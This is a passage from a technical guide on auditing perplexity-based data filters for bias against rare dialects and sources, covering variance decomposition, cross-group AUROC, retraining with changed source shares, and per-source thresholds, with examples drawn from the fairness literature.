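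Each source also needs enough text. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures perplexity separately in 546 domains, uses about 100,000 tokens per domain to keep the estimates stable.

With labels, the developer can compare average scores. In the example, good pages from the rare source score 0.7 worse than good pages from the common one. That comparison can't show whether the gap comes from the dialect itself or from differences in subject and genre.

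Matched pairs help separate these explanations. Suppose writers fluent in both varieties rewrite 200 good dialect pages in standard English, and the average score improves by 0.5. Wording accounts for about 0.5 of the gap, and subject or genre probably accounts for the other 0.2. Writers may also tidy a text as they convert it, so they should rewrite some pages within the dialect to show how much rewriting alone changes the score.

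The size of the difference matters more than its statistical significance. Park and colleagues had enough edited manuscripts to detect tiny shifts in detector scores, but the shifts were large enough to matter by conventional standards in only 7 of the 13 detectors.

Matched pairs show that the score responds to dialect, but not that the dialect's rarity is the cause. Further tests can check some of the other explanations. For example, Yang's character-by-character test also covered reasoning accuracy, where the gap between the dialects widened in five of nine models and narrowed in four.

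### How much of the variance follows source

The next step compares the effect of source with everything else that moves the score. The usual measure is eta squared:

η² = variation between source averages / total variation

Both quantities are sums of squared differences from the overall average. In the example, source explains 17% of the variation, quality explains 22%, and differences between pages of the same source and quality explain the remaining 61%. (For a protein model, species would take the place of source.)

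This share depends on how many texts each source contributes. The table changes only the rare source's share of the sample.

| Rare source's share of the sample | Variation explained by source | Good rare pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% | 23% |
| 50% | 36% | 23% |

A source effect that looks negligible in the whole sample can therefore be severe for the few people it affects. A developer should report the gap in nats as well, or sample the sources equally.

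Eta squared also exaggerates the effect when there are many small sources. With 50 sources of ten texts each and no real differences between them, chance alone would give an η² of about 10%. Omega squared corrects for this:

ω² = (SS_source − df · MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

SS is a sum of squares, df is the number of sources minus one, and MS_error is the variance within sources. *SafetyRepro* (2026), which studies how settings such as prompt templates affect safety benchmark scores, uses eta squared to divide up the total variation and omega squared to assess each setting on its own.

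Even if source explains a large share of the variation in scores, that does not prove the score is biased. If one source has more bad text, some of its effect on the score is justified. The developer can include quality in the same analysis, but when source and quality are strongly correlated, the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

### Comparing AUROC within and across sources

Within each source, the AUROC is 0.86, meaning that a random bad page has an 86% chance of scoring worse than a random good one. This suggests that the filter works equally well for both sources. But the AUROC for the pooled pages also includes comparisons between bad pages from one source and good pages from the other.

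| Bad page from | Good page from | Chance that the bad page scores worse | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common source | Common source | 0.86 | 81% |
| Rare source | Rare source | 0.86 | 1% |
| Rare source | Common source | 0.99 | 9% |
| Common source | Rare source | 0.43 | 9% |

A good rare page scores worse than a bad common page 57% of the time. The pooled AUROC of 0.83 barely reflects this. It averages the four figures, weighted by their share of comparisons, so the easy comparisons in the third row offset much of the failure in the fourth.

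Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general formula and a real example. They trained a model to predict which US defendants would avoid reoffending, using data collected for an investigation of the COMPAS risk tool. The model seemed slightly better for Black defendants, with a within-group AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.701 for white defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer in only 60.4% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3%. An algorithm designed to improve ranking produced nearly the same gap.

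Pooled AUROC can rise even when the score does not improve. If 60% of the rare source's pages were bad instead of 20%, pooled AUROC would increase from 0.83 to 0.87 because more of the comparisons would be easy. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a similar problem with a measure that pools one group with a background sample. That measure changes with the balance of positive and negative cases, even when the shift in the group's scores stays the same. Only a perfect pooled AUROC rules out the problem, since, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) notes, it requires every within-group and cross-group AUROC to be 1.

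*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting the cross-group figures separately. It also compares texts that have the same quality label but come from different groups. In the worked example, a good rare page scores worse than a good common page 89% of the time, where 50% would mean no source effect. The filter is therefore slightly better at telling the two sources apart than at telling good pages from bad.

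These comparisons show who is affected by the errors, but not what causes them. They also depend on the quality labels. If readers mark dialect pages as bad because they dislike the dialect, a biased score will appear accurate.

### Changing the source's share and scoring again

To test whether frequency is the cause, the developer has to change it. Suppose a developer trains a second scoring model with ten times as much of the rare source, keeps the total amount of training the same, and scores the same pages. If the average for good rare pages falls from 3.7 to 3.4 while good common pages stay at 3.0, the original scarcity caused at least 0.3 of the 0.7 gap. The remaining 0.4 could come from scarcity that the new mixture didn't remove, or from tokenization or intrinsic predictability. (For a filter based only on word counts, this step needs no training, as in Seo and colleagues' experiment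 with Chinese.)

Continuing to train an existing model takes less compute than training a new one. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained a small model, CroissantLLM, on a further 30 million tokens of mostly encyclopedic, literary and news text from Québec. Its perplexity fell from 17.24 to 15.63 on Québec French and rose from 8.31 to 9.89 on standard French. The gap narrowed from 0.73 to 0.46 nats per token, but nearly two-thirds of that came from the model getting worse at standard French. An audit should therefore report both scores as well as the gap.

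The test texts also have to stay the same. When Khan and colleagues left literary works out of the training mixture, perplexity on Québec French improved from 15.91 to 10.46, but the model's score on a test of regional expressions fell from 33.7% to 28.3%. Better likelihood therefore does not prove better understanding. Khan and colleagues attribute the better perplexity to an easier set of held-out texts. If those texts changed with the training mixture, perplexities from different runs are not comparable, and the fall from 17.24 to 15.63 may also be partly an artefact.

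A small trial run can mislead when the full run will repeat the rare source. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of dialect text and plans to make it 10% of a 10-billion-token run, so the model will train on each dialect text ten times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long, the same 10% share would not cover the dialect collection even once. Keeping only one-sixteenth of the collection for the trial restores the ten repetitions.

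Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested this correction in *Repetition Mismatch* while looking for the best mixture of Wikipedia articles and web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best web share predicted from a single short trial was off by 0.85 without the correction and by 0.10 with it. In their smallest model, though, the correction made the single-trial prediction worse, and trials at several lengths could also give good predictions without it. They did not measure how a source's share affects its likelihood penalty, but uncontrolled repetition would distort that measurement as well.

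Testing several shares allows the developer to fit a curve, although the choice of formula matters for very rare sources. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes two options. In simplified form, with r as the source's share and the amount of training fixed:

power law: loss = A / r^α

exponential: loss = c + k · exp(−t · r)

As the share approaches zero, loss grows without limit under the power law but levels off at c + k under the exponential. The exponential is more plausible for a dialect, since a model can learn much of the dialect from the standard language. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) interprets c as a floor that doesn't depend on the mixture. This floor includes both the text's intrinsic difficulty and whatever a model of that size and training length fails to learn.

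A developer who can't train new models can compare existing ones trained on different corpora. *Paloma* ranks domains by their median perplexity across models, as a rough guide to difficulty. If one model's perplexity on a domain is unusually high compared with that median, a gap in its training data is a likely reason. But a source that is rare in every corpus will look difficult.

### Separate thresholds and standardised scores

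The simplest correction in the example is to give the rare source its own cut, at 4.1. This keeps 84% of its good pages and 31% of its bad ones, exactly as in the common source. Standardisation achieves the same thing by converting each score to

z = (score − average for the source) / standard deviation for the source

and then applying one cut to z. Pooled AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.86. Neither correction improves the ranking of pages within a source, so the filter still keeps nearly a third of the bad pages.

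Developers set separate thresholds in two main ways. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, scores a clean sample in each language and sets the cut at the 80th percentile, which rejects about a fifth of clean text by design. The project then raised the cut by hand in languages where it was flagging good text. The other way is to set thresholds from all the text, clean or not, as CCNet does when it splits each language into thirds. For the corpus *CCI4.0* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues sorted documents into 26 subject areas with a classifier and removed the 0.5% with the highest loss in each. Texts about games had the highest losses and texts about law and government had some of the lowest, so a single cut would have removed far more of the texts about games.

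Both methods depend on accurate source labels. Suppose that half of the good pages a classifier labels as dialect actually come from the common source. A cut that keeps 84% of this mixed group would be about 3.9 instead of 4.1, and it would keep only 69% of the real dialect pages in the group. If the classifier also misses 30% of dialect pages, so that the old cut of 3.4 applies to them, the filter keeps about 55% of good dialect pages overall. That is much better than the 23% kept under the old cut alone, but far below the 84% kept with accurate labels. The filter would also keep 77% of bad common pages mislabelled as dialect, compared with 31% of those labelled correctly.

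*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) analyses group-specific corrections when each group label is wrong with some probability. Real labelling errors may be less random. For example, Deas and colleagues' classifier mistook lists of search terms and artists' names for dialect, and those lists probably also have unusual likelihoods. If a prompt filter used a more lenient threshold for dialect, an attacker could exploit it by imitating the dialect.

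Thresholds are less reliable for small groups. If a threshold were set using 25 good pages, the share of good pages it keeps would typically be off by about 7 percentage points by chance. With 400 pages, the error would be about 2 points. Pages by the same author are not independent, so a source with few authors needs even more pages for the same precision. A developer could combine similar sources to get a larger sample, but then the dialects within the group would share one threshold again.

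### When one source really does contain more bad text

Now suppose that 60% of the rare source's pages are bad, while the common source stays at 20%. The scores within each group don't change. The average page from the rare source now scores 0.94 worse than the average one from the common source. The source effect accounts for 0.70 of that gap, and the extra bad pages account for 0.24. Standardisation removes the whole gap and makes the two sources look equally good on average.

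The table compares four ways to set the rare source's cut. In the common source, the cut at 3.4 removes 27% of all pages, and 8% of the pages it keeps are bad.

| What the rare source's cut matches | Cut | Good pages kept | Bad pages kept | Bad pages among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The common source's cut | 3.40 | 23% | 1% | 7% |
| The estimated risk at the common source's cut | 3.62 | 42% | 5% | 14% |
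| The share of good pages kept | 4.10 | 84% | 31% | 35% |
| The share of all pages removed | 4.39 | 96% | 59% | 48% |

The last rule has the same effect as a cutoff set at a percentile of unlabelled text, and nearly half of the pages it keeps are bad. A cutoff based on clean text still keeps good pages from both sources at the same rate, but it lets through a much larger proportion of bad pages from the rare source.

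The second rule follows Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), who argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a decision-maker should usually estimate each case's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it helps, and then treat equally risky cases alike. In the original example, a common page with a score of 3.4 and a rare page with a score of 4.1 each have a 27% chance of being bad. If 60% of the rare pages are bad, a rare page reaches 27% at a score of 3.62.

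This rule keeps only 42% of good rare pages, half the rate for the common source. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that such differences in error rates are expected when risk differs between groups, and that equalizing the rates means treating some riskier cases as safe or some safer cases as risky. They also acknowledge that there can be reasons to use different thresholds, such as when mistakes harm one group more. A developer who wants to preserve scarce dialect text might reasonably accept more bad pages to keep the good ones.

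The choice depends on whether the 60% is real, which the likelihood score can't show. A source effect alone could make the average 0.94 worse, with no extra bad pages. The developer needs quality labels from people who understand the source, and even those labels can be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrest records, which can overstate how often a group offends if police arrest its members more often for the same behaviour.

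### When to use a direct classifier

Separate thresholds can correct a shift between sources, but they won't help if AUROC within each source is close to 0.5, because the score then doesn't capture the intended property. *propella-1* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling training documents, notes that fluent nonsense gets a good perplexity score while useful code and conversation get poor ones. Perplexity was also a weak indicator of hate speech in Luccioni and Viviano's web data. In such cases, training a classifier on labelled examples of the property makes more sense.

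Such a classifier can be less sensitive to style than perplexity. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, on whether medical answers were correct. They had a model rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual online post. Perplexity ranged from 8.6 to 62.0 across the styles. A probe trained only on the textbook versions lost about 0.10 of AUROC on the other styles. (Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer of the model for each style using the test results, so the loss in practice would probably be larger.)

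The same probe lost 0.12 on questions from another collection and 0.21 on questions from a second. Rewriting questions from the second collection in the original format showed that format did not explain the loss. A developer who tested only for style would have missed the larger problem. The probe's raw scores were also poor estimates of the probability that an answer was correct, so a threshold chosen on one collection might not suit another.

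A classifier therefore needs the same audit, with its own score in place of likelihood. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues found more likely to remove African American Language were classifiers or automated raters, and professional editing substantially changed the scores of some trained detectors in Park and colleagues' study. For the last step, the developer should vary the source's share of both the classifier's labelled examples and the underlying language model's training data. A classifier trained on few good examples from a source may be worse at separating good pages from bad ones in that source. Suppose its AUROC is 0.95 in the common source and 0.70 in the rare one. Separate thresholds could equalise the share of good pages it keeps, but it would let through a much larger share of the rare source's bad pages. Reducing those errors would take a better classifier, probably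 one trained on more labelled examples from that source.
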